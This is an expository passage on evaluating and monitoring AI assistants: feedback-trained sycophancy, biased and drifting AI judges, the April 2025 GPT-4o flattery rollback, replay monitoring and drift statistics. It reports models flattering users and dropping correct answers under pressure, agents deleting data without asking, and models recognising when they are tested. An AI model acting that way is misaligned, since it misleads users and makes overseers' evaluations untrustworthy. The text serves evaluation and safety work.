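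Of the 232 conversations accepted for the larger model, only 47 had succeeded. The second model had usually read the customers correctly, because their thanks were sincere. After 30 days, the trained agent completed 4 percent of its test tasks, down from 23 percent. Training on the true outcomes also lowered the overall result, to 13 percent, and with three runs of each kind, that difference could be chance. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, at 2 percent against 35 percent. These were small models with simulated customers, so the proportions may be very different in a real service, but no method of reading reactions can reveal what the user did not know.

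Politeness can distort feedback even when users can see the result. In Kongsilp's simulated web shop, some customers whose purchase had failed thanked the agent for trying and left. One version of the second model mistook this for success. In three of five runs, the agent learned from such conversations on the first night and almost stopped buying anything. A revised version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0 percent of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8 percent.

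For two weeks, four of the five runs with the revised version stayed close to the runs trained on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, so the agent learned from only about two conversations a day. By day 60 it had lost most of its gains, and Kongsilp could not establish why.

Agreement is harder still, since users may see it and like it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same GPT model different instructions and tested how well it kept to correct answers when a user repeatedly challenged them. It was right 81.9 percent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6 percent with no special instructions, and 8.7 percent when told to be strongly agreeable. About 400 people then used one of these assistants, or a mildly agreeable one, to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written.

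People found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Their final emails were about equally good whichever assistant they had used. The agreeable assistants did not score higher than the one without special instructions, so users seem to have disliked being contradicted more than they enjoyed extra praise. The conversations were about opinions and writing, not the factual questions of the accuracy test, so the study shows that people give lower ratings to an assistant that maintains its position, but not that they prefer false answers.

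When people can compare assistants directly, many choose the flattering one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

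*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions among ChatGPT users and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9 percent of them, including the fear that it validates harmful thoughts. Other users valued the validation and said it helped their mental health. A reward that averages over both groups will favor the preferences of whichever group uses the feedback buttons more often.

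Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes wherever they exist. For a coding agent, these could be the results of tests that the agent did not write. Matters of opinion may have no such check, so reactions to them are safest as a guide to style. Han and colleagues similarly considered heart reactions useful only for tone.

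Kongsilp also suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, because they don't do these things out of politeness. Waiting for these actions conflicts with a fast training cycle. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. If a bug takes a week to appear, up to 33 newer versions may have replaced the one that wrote it, so the evidence is no longer on-policy. A developer can still use late evidence to check whether training on quick reactions rewarded the right edits.

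## Testing a retrained model before release

A release test is the last chance to catch a fault introduced by raters, the reward model or users' reactions. The usual checks are fixed sets of test questions, scores from AI judges, trials by expert staff, and A/B tests on a small share of users. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users did well on most of these checks, partly because one of them measured the same thing that training had rewarded.

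### What fixed test sets can show

With a fixed test set, the old and new versions answer the same questions, so a large difference in scores must come from the models or from whoever grades them. The set covers only faults that somebody has thought of. OpenAI builds some of its test sets from real conversations in which its earlier models responded badly (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Such a set shows whether known faults have become rarer, but its error rates don't show how often those faults occur in ordinary use.

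Some faults appear only in long conversations, so OpenAI also uses a language model to simulate a difficult user over many turns when it tests how a model handles self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

Another method is to replay past work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent. It removed the last turn from each conversation and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new one, while another model simulated any tool replies. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. Replay includes requests that no test writer would have invented. But the earlier turns come from conversations with older models, so replay can't show how people would behave after weeks with the new one.

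Models also increasingly recognise tests. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of awareness in 41 percent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

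### Expert trials and A/B tests

Expert testers can notice faults that no test question covers. However, they read few replies, and a tester who reads 200 has an 82 percent chance of never seeing a fault that occurs in one of every 1,000 replies. Their impressions are also hard to weigh against a table of scores, especially when they can say only that something feels wrong.

An A/B test covers far more conversations, and users bring their own tasks. But its results are averages, which can hide harm to a small group. If a new version makes 98 percent of users 2 points more satisfied and the other 2 percent 50 points less satisfied, average satisfaction rises by about 1 point. A fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000 would affect about two people in a test on 20,000, too few to show in the totals. A short test also ends before slow effects such as dependence can develop.

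Testing a retrained model on users' reactions misses the same problems as training on them, and so does screening versions with predicted reactions, as Meta does before a live test.

### How AI judges favour familiar text

A large test set produces more answers than people can read, so developers have AI judges score most of them. These judges tend to score their own writing higher. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked the eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one.

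A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. The researchers therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. Judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average, with gaps ranging from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting wins alone would have been misleading, because Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them highest, and its gap was 0.97.

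Simple remedies hardly helped. Without a scoring guide, the average gap was 1.26 places. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the gap by only 0.09, so the bias probably comes from the text itself. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, which is a particular problem after RLHF because it often makes answers longer. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their comparison with doctors' rankings, so the study shows that judges disagree about their own work but doesn't establish which of them is right.

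Judges also favour related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models and found that judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, judges assigned each token of a related model's text about twice the probability they assigned a token from another family, and adjusting for this cut the estimated effect by 61 percent.

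The order of the answers had a much larger effect. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55 percent of pairs. A judge choosing at random would do so in 50 percent, so the judges must have been responding partly to position. These were older models, and newer ones may be more consistent. A developer can present each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the winner changes, though this also discards any real preference the judge had.

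In a release test, the old version, the new version and the judge may all belong to one model family, in which case the judge is probably biased towards whichever version writes more like it. If the judge also supplied rewards during training, the new version has already moved towards the judge's preferences, so a high score shows little more than that training worked as designed. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several families, which reduces this problem, but those judges may still all favour long answers.

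### When the judge is updated

Companies replace their models within months, and a new model used as a judge may apply a different standard under the same instructions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked twenty models to review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The share of papers placed on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 5.5 than for Opus 4.6, which was seven months older, and 53 points lower for a later Gemini model than for an earlier one. Running the same version twice changed the verdict on at most 5 of about 24 papers.

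The two Opus versions still differed by 79 points when the models were told that about 30 percent of papers are accepted. Their rankings of the papers were much closer, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order). A fixed pass mark can therefore become useless after an update even when the judge still sorts good work from bad fairly well.

An update to an LLM judge can also make it worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared judges of student essays across five version changes. All five shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and four also changed how closely the judge agreed with human scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that an update to a Mistral model put 93 percent of its scores on a single value. A release pipeline would still receive scores from such a judge, but they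 could hardly distinguish a better model version from a worse one.

Anchor items can reveal these changes, as they can with human raters. Rescoring 20 anchor essays was enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five version changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used human-labelled anchors to decide whether a change in scores came from the product or the judge. The method correctly identified the judge as the source in all 60 runs with a real change of Gemini version. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition adds another chance of a false positive.

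For a release decision, the developer can also have the new judge score the old version's stored answers. Suppose the old judge passed 90 percent of the old version's answers, and the new judge passes 84 percent of the new version's. If the new judge passes only 80 percent of the old version's answers, the new version is 4 points better by the new judge's standard, despite the apparent 6-point decline.

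### Criteria that change as people read

The standard can also change because the people in charge revise their idea of a good answer. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out some of those criteria only by reading the outputs. A team testing a travel assistant might start by checking whether each reply answers the question. After reading fifty replies, it might notice invented opening hours and add a rule against unsupported facts.

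Criteria drift is especially likely at a release, because the new version may produce kinds of answers that the old one never did. Shankar and colleagues point out that any change to the pipeline can cause it, including a switch to another model. Using an AI judge does not remove the problem, because the judge follows criteria that people wrote after seeing earlier outputs.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs, and reported a similar pattern when language models wrote the criteria. It raises the question of whether this is real drift or a reaction to the particular examples. A team could check by writing criteria from one half of the outputs and applying them to the other half. A criterion that rarely matters in the second half was probably a reaction to a few odd outputs. Once the team settles on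 new criteria, it has to grade the old version of the model by them too, or it will be comparing the two versions by different standards.

### Correcting a judge with human ratings

A fairly small human sample can correct a judge's average score. Suppose an AI judge passes 90 percent of 10,000 answers. People also rate 500 of them, chosen at random, with these results:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
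|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 410 | 40 | 450 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

The judge and the people agree on 90 percent of the sample, but the judge passes half of the 80 answers that the people fail. The judge's pass rate in the sample is 90 percent and the people's is 84 percent, so the judge's is 6 points too high. Subtracting those 6 points from its pass rate on all 10,000 answers gives a corrected estimate of 84 percent.

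Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j - Y_j\big)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate on the full test, $m$ is the number of answers people also rated, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the people's verdicts on answer $j$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With $n$ answers in the full test and disagreement on a share $D$ of the human sample, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

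$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{D - (\hat p - \hat\theta)^2}{m}}$$

In the example, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points. The 500 human ratings alone would give the same 84 percent with a margin of 3.2 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add only a little precision. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses this gain as an effective sample size, the number of human ratings that would give the same margin without a judge, which is about 670 here. If the judge disagreed with people on a fifth of the answers instead of a tenth, the margin would be 3.9 points, and the developer would do better to use the human ratings alone.

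Uncorrected judge scores can also hide improvements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that an imperfect judge tends to overrate poor models and underrate very good ones. The judge in the table passes about 98 percent of good answers and 50 percent of bad ones, so if the true pass rate rises by 10 points, the pass rate it measures rises by less than 5.

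Lee and colleagues prefer a correction that uses these two error rates:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $q_1$ is the share of good answers the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of bad answers it fails. In the example it also gives 84 percent, but with a wider margin of about 4.7 points. Its advantage appears when the test questions differ from those in the human sample. Suppose the developer moves to a harder test on which people would pass only 60 percent of the answers. The same judge would pass about 79 percent. Subtracting the old 6 points would give 73 percent, while the formula from Lee and colleagues gives the correct 60.

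Their formula still assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and a retrained model can change them. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF, and an AI judge may be just as easy to persuade. The safest course is to collect new human ratings for each version, from raters whose standards have not drifted. Both methods correct only the average and do not identify which of the remaining 9,500 answers the judge got wrong, so a developer cannot use them to correct individual scores for training.

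### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combined several changes in this update, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how the company chose the final version. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a candidate that staff called HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

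The offline tests of behaviour also generally looked good. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and the company had discussed the risk for some time. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Some staff had doubts about the model, but the two accounts differ on how clearly they expressed them. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had favourable numbers and launched the update despite the doubts of a few experienced people, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

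The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Complaints followed at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, staff changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

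The restored version, from late March, was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said as much when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback does not remove faults that the restored version already had. An A/B test that compares each version only with the last one can also miss such faults, because they can grow a little with every release without any single comparison looking alarming.

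OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and the newspaper's account is similar. Neither OpenAI statement compares models trained with and without the thumbs reward, so the size of its contribution remains unknown.

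### Why the A/B test was not independent

Thumbs ratings served both as a reward in training and as a measure of success in the A/B test. Because the test used new conversations, it could have caught a model that had merely learned quirks of the old ratings, but not one that had learned a bias that past and present users share, such as a liking for flattery.

The other A/B measures offered little protection against flattery, because side-by-side choices and daily return also depend partly on how much people enjoy the replies. Picking the winner from several candidates selected further for enjoyable replies, much as best-of-N sampling does with single answers. If the candidates had been equally useful and differed only in how much they flattered, the A/B test would have tended to pick the most flattering one.

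An independent test needs a standard that doesn't depend on users' approval. To test for sycophancy, a developer can ask questions with known answers, have the user insist on a wrong answer, and count how often the model agrees. The hands-on testers also supplied independent evidence, since nobody had trained the model to please them.

### Whether sycophancy can now stop a release

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

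In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for mental health, graded by language models. These cover some of the most serious consequences of sycophancy, but a model can pass both and still praise a hopeless business plan.

A release in August 2026 suggests that a poor test result does not always stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than ChatGPT's previous default model in simulated conversations about self-harm. The company released it anyway because it had seen no increase in poor responses about self-harm in online experiments, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

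As in 2025, online results outweighed a warning from elsewhere. This time, though, staff looked for the specific harm in the online data instead of relying on general approval, and the simulated conversations were deliberately extreme. Even so, limited online experiments are worst at measuring rare harms. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that the model had to pass before most staff could use it, so some tests of behaviour can now delay even internal use. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a sycophancy score has ever delayed a model's use, because companies publish results mainly for the models they release.

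Developers report lower sycophancy scores for newer models. In Anthropic's own tests, its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), a review of such claims. This relative drop does not show how often the newer models are still sycophantic.

The result also depends on how the test presents the user. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested models on medical exam questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Leading models' accuracy collapsed when the user's message said "I am a medical expert". It fell much less when the expert role was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions. A release test that put the role only in the system prompt could pass a model that abandons correct answers when a user claims to be a doctor.

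## Detecting degradation after deployment

A model that passed its release tests can still get worse after deployment. Users make new kinds of requests, servers develop faults, and a pipeline that retrains on user reactions may release a new version before anyone has evaluated the previous one. A developer can look for signs of degradation in four places.

| What the developer watches | What this can catch | Usual delay | What it misses |
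|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the prompts | New topics, new kinds of user | Hours to days | A model that gets worse at the same prompts |
| Outputs: the responses | New habits, server faults | Minutes to days | Whether a response was right |
| Outcomes: what happened afterwards | Real errors and harm | Days to months | Cases that nobody follows up |
| Feedback: ratings and complaints | Failures that users notice | Hours to weeks | Faults that users like or can't see |

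Few of these methods have agreed standards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Workshop participants said they lacked correct answers to test against, normal levels to compare with, and thresholds for raising an alarm.

### Changes in what users ask

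Suppose emotional-support prompts rise from 10 to 20 percent of an assistant's traffic. The usual measure of such a shift is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether their applicants have changed:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here $q_j$ is the old share of category $j$ and $p_j$ is its new share. If there are two categories, emotional support and everything else, and emotional support grows from 10% to 20% of conversations, the index is 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one, so the share of emotional conversations can double without setting off an alarm.

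These bands come from a proposal by Lewis, a writer on credit scoring, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). They have no statistical basis, as Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, explains, because the size of index that chance can produce depends on the number of prompts and categories. If nothing has changed, the quantity

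$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of prompts in the old and new samples. With two categories, it exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. In the example, 1,000 prompts from each period give a value of 41, and even 100 from each give 4.05.

Engineers sometimes multiply the index by $m$ alone, which is correct only when the old sample is far larger than the new one. In Ba's simulations with five categories and two samples of equal size, this mistake raised the false alarm rate from 5 to about 32 percent.

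With very large samples, a test can flag changes too small to matter. For example, with a million prompts from each period, a rise from 10.0 to 10.1 percent is statistically significant. Ba recommends reporting the size of a change and the categories responsible for it along with the test result. A test on a small sample that finds no change is weak evidence of stability unless it had a good chance of detecting a change that matters.

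The index becomes infinite when a category is empty in one of the samples. Engineers often merge that category with another or leave it out of the sum. If the category is a new kind of request, either fix hides the change they were looking for. Ba suggests the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite.

An alarm triggered by a change in a model's inputs does not show that the model is doing worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that ordinary tests for shifts also raise alarms when the shift is harmless. Liu and colleagues found that reward models can lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of their material changes, so an alarm can still help developers decide where to collect new ratings.

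### False alarms from daily tests

PSI needs categories, so for a number such as prompt length, engineers can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. For each length, the test compares the share of prompts in each period that are that long or shorter, then takes the largest gap between the two periods. If 60 percent of last month's prompts had at most 50 words but only 45 percent of this month's do, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points. The test handles one measurement at a time, so a test of prompt length would miss a change of topic that didn't affect the lengths.

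Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare an old sample of whole texts with a new one, once software has turned each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. It adds the average similarity between pairs of old texts to the average similarity between pairs of new texts, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new texts. The result is near zero if both samples come from the same source. MMD's sensitivity to differences depends on the formula for similarity, called the kernel.

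*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often drift tests raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Singh drew a daily batch from the same census data for 30 simulated days and ran the simulation five times. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm.

| Records per day | PSI above 0.2 | KS test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
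| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Ba's formula explains part of the pattern for PSI. With ten categories, a very large reference sample and no change in the data, the index averages about 9 divided by the batch size. That average is 0.18 for a batch of 50 records, which is close to the alarm level, and 0.045 for a batch of 200.

A test can also raise few false alarms because it is insensitive. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90 percent of the days with drift. MMD with its default kernel almost never did. The data were tables of census records, so the ranking may not hold for text.

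Monitoring many measures at once produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests a day, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm will occur on 64 percent of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduces false alarms but causes drift to be missed. However, the published counts are identical with and without the correction.

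Ba's simulation gives clearer evidence on this trade-off. Five of its 20 measures had really changed. Without a correction for multiple tests, 26 percent of alarms were false. The Bonferroni correction removed nearly all the false alarms but found only 61 percent of the real changes. The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a looser threshold further down the list. It found 91 percent of the real changes, and about 5 percent of its alarms were false.

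Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present on one day in 100, and a monitor detects it 90 percent of the time but also goes off on 5 percent of normal days. Only about 15 percent of its alarms are real, and staff may start to ignore them.

### Fixed prompts and counts of behaviour

A developer can check whether a model's answers have changed by sending it the same set of prompts every hour or day and comparing the answers over time. Input tests can't detect this kind of change. Since the prompts stay the same, any lasting change comes from the model, its instructions or the machines it runs on. Answers to the same prompt can also differ by chance, so the developer has to send each prompt more than once.

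In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) simplified this method by sending only the prompt "x" and recording the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages over several.

One study made small changes to five open models and measured how well three methods distinguished the changed models from the originals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a single-letter test scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comparison of longer answers scored 0.670. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error, but a year of hourly checks on GPT-4.1 would cost $0.14 with the single-letter test and $332 with the algebra questions.

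Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial model services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. A developer whose pipeline uses another company's model as an AI judge could use this method to detect changes in the judge. The method doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse, and only 23 percent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, disclosed the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case where the user sees only the text.

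Rerunning prompts can show whether a change matters only if the prompts test something that matters. A developer could rerun its sycophancy test every day, for instance. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies a similar approach to brand recommendations. It repeats each prompt, compares earlier and later answers using the population stability index (PSI), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test and a test of how many brands the answers mention, and records the model version for every call. Without that record, an auditor couldn't tell whether a difference came from a new version or from random variation. Developers also have to keep the prompts and answers out of later training data, or the model may learn the test.

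Counting behaviours in real conversations covers traffic that a fixed set of prompts leaves out. Software can count refusals, apologies and replies that open with praise, or measure the average length of answers. OpenAI counted uses of "goblin" in this way, and Cursor tracked how often Composer edited code. These measures can show a change within hours because every response contributes, but someone has to choose what to count. A change in the count may also reflect a change in the prompts. If more people ask for medical advice, refusals can rise even though the model treats each question as before.

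In shadow running, a new model receives copies of real requests while users still see only the old model's answers. The developer can compare the two on refusals, length, errors or an AI judge's scores without exposing users to the new model's bad replies. But users never react to the new model's answers, and the later turns of each conversation respond to the old model's answers. For an agent, the developer also has to simulate the tools, since two models can't both cancel the same booking. Running both models roughly doubles the computation.

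### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The best evidence of quality is the outcome, such as whether the code worked or the patient recovered. This evidence often arrives late, and sometimes nobody records it. In radiology, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as largely manual and reactive, relying on informal complaints, past cases and reports of harm.

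Automation can also remove the human judgments used to detect degradation. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting software in the UK report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals could then no longer compare the software's report with a radiologist's. Reports of harm are too rare to replace this comparison, so the article suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal.

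If the software wrongly clears one X-ray in 200, re-reading 600 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. The selection has to be random because complaints reveal only errors that someone has noticed. A developer of a chat assistant can do the same by having experts check the facts in a random sample of replies, including those that users liked.

While outcomes are unavailable, a hospital can track substitutes such as the model's confidence and the share of patients it classifies as high-risk. *TRIAGE*, on the evaluation of clinical AI, recommends combining these measures with regular tests on new patients. It also recommends examining groups of patients separately, because a stable average can hide a decline in one group.

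Other methods estimate a model's accuracy without new correct answers. The simplest, importance weighting, reweights old test results to match the new mix of inputs. Suppose an assistant gave good answers to 90 percent of ordinary questions and 70 percent of emotional ones. If emotional questions rise from 10 to 20 percent of traffic, its estimated quality falls from 88 to 86 percent. Some other methods use the model's stated confidence, and others check how often models that fit the same earlier data give different answers on new cases.

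Methods that reuse old results generally assume that the relation between input and correct output has not changed, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. Importance weighting also requires the model to stay the same. For example, if retraining cuts the share of good answers to emotional questions from 70 to 50 percent, true overall quality falls from 86 to 82 percent, but the estimate stays at 86. These methods therefore suit a stable model with changing users better than a model that the developer keeps retraining.

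A few new labels can limit this error. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) tracks gradual shifts from one batch of data to the next, quantifies the uncertainty of each estimate, and requests labels where they would help most. A developer with a small budget for experts could use such a method to choose which replies the experts read, but would still need some random checks for faults that don't show up in the estimate.

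### Slow changes in user ratings

Feedback arrives sooner than most outcomes. Suppose 2.0 percent of rated messages normally get a thumbs-down, and a new version raises this to 2.1 percent. No single day looks unusual, but the small excesses add up. A rule from industrial quality control called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k\big)$$

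Here $x_t$ is the rate on day $t$, $\mu_0$ is the normal rate, and $k$ is an allowance for harmless variation. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold $h$. With an allowance of 0.05 percentage points and a threshold of 0.5, each day at 2.1 percent adds 0.05 to the total, so the alarm goes off after about ten days.

These settings work only with enough ratings. With 82,000 ratings a day, random variation is about as large as the allowance, and false alarms are extremely rare. With 10,000 a day, a false alarm would occur about every 100 days, according to a standard approximation. With 1,000 a day, one would occur about every six days, which is sooner than the rule could detect the real change.

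CUSUM also requires a known normal rate, but ADWIN (adaptive windowing) does not. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part, and the window grows again until the next change. After an alarm, however, the worse rate becomes the new standard of comparison, so staff need a separate record of the earlier normal rate.

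Both methods measure only the people who give feedback. According to Rao and colleagues, workshop participants expected users to ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Unhappy users may also stop using the product. If half of those who give thumbs-down ratings leave, the thumbs-down rate falls from 2.0 to about 1.0 percent although nothing has improved. Developers should therefore track how many people give ratings and how many leave, as well as the ratings themselves.

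### How many ratings a comparison needs

To compare two versions directly, a developer needs enough ratings of each. For a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number in each group is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the average of the two rates and $\Delta$ is the difference between them. Detecting a rise in thumbs-down ratings from 2.0 to 2.2 percent takes about 82,000 rated messages per group. If users rate 1 percent of messages, each version has to answer about 8 million.

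Detecting a small rise through ratings takes eight days if each version handles a million messages a day. A version that lasts five hours, like those of Cursor's Composer, would need to handle messages at a rate of nearly 40 million a day. A developer can still catch large faults in that time, because detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent takes only about 3,900 ratings. Developers can also count behaviours, such as opening a reply with praise. These counts use every message, so detecting the same small rise in the share of replies that open with praise would take 82,000 messages instead of 8 million.

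Small faults can still accumulate from version to version. If each new version raises the thumbs-down rate by 0.01 percentage points, detecting the change between one version and the next would take about 31 million ratings per group. With an update every five hours, the rate rises by 0.33 points over 33 updates in a week, and detecting that rise by comparing the latest version with the one from the start of the week would take only about 31,000 ratings per group. A developer who updates this often should compare new versions with a much older one as well as with the previous one.

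### Staged rollouts and groups that keep the old model

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new version to perhaps 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone, and checks for problems at each stage before continuing. This limits the number of people a fault can harm, but the first stage produces little data. In a service with ten million messages a day, 1 percent of traffic yields about 1,000 ratings daily. With one day of ratings, the developer could reliably detect a rise in the thumbs-down share from 2 percent to about 3.4 percent, but not a smaller one.

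After the rollout, a developer can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users, called a holdback group, on the old model. If thumbs-down ratings rise from 2.0 to 2.4 percent in both groups, the cause is probably outside the model, such as a news event or a change to the rating button. If they rise only among users of the new model, the model is probably the cause. Comparing this month's ratings with last month's can't distinguish between these causes.

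A holdback group can also reveal slow effects such as dependence, if it lasts for months and each user stays in the same group. But some people miss improvements, and the company has to maintain an old model. If the old version has a known safety fault, keeping people on it may be unacceptable.

### How long faults lasted at Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of six faults that its checks missed. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three of them, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes the other three. None came from training on feedback, but they show how long a decline in quality can last at a company with extensive monitoring. The table covers five of the six.

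| Fault | Began | Fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters and errors appeared in output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
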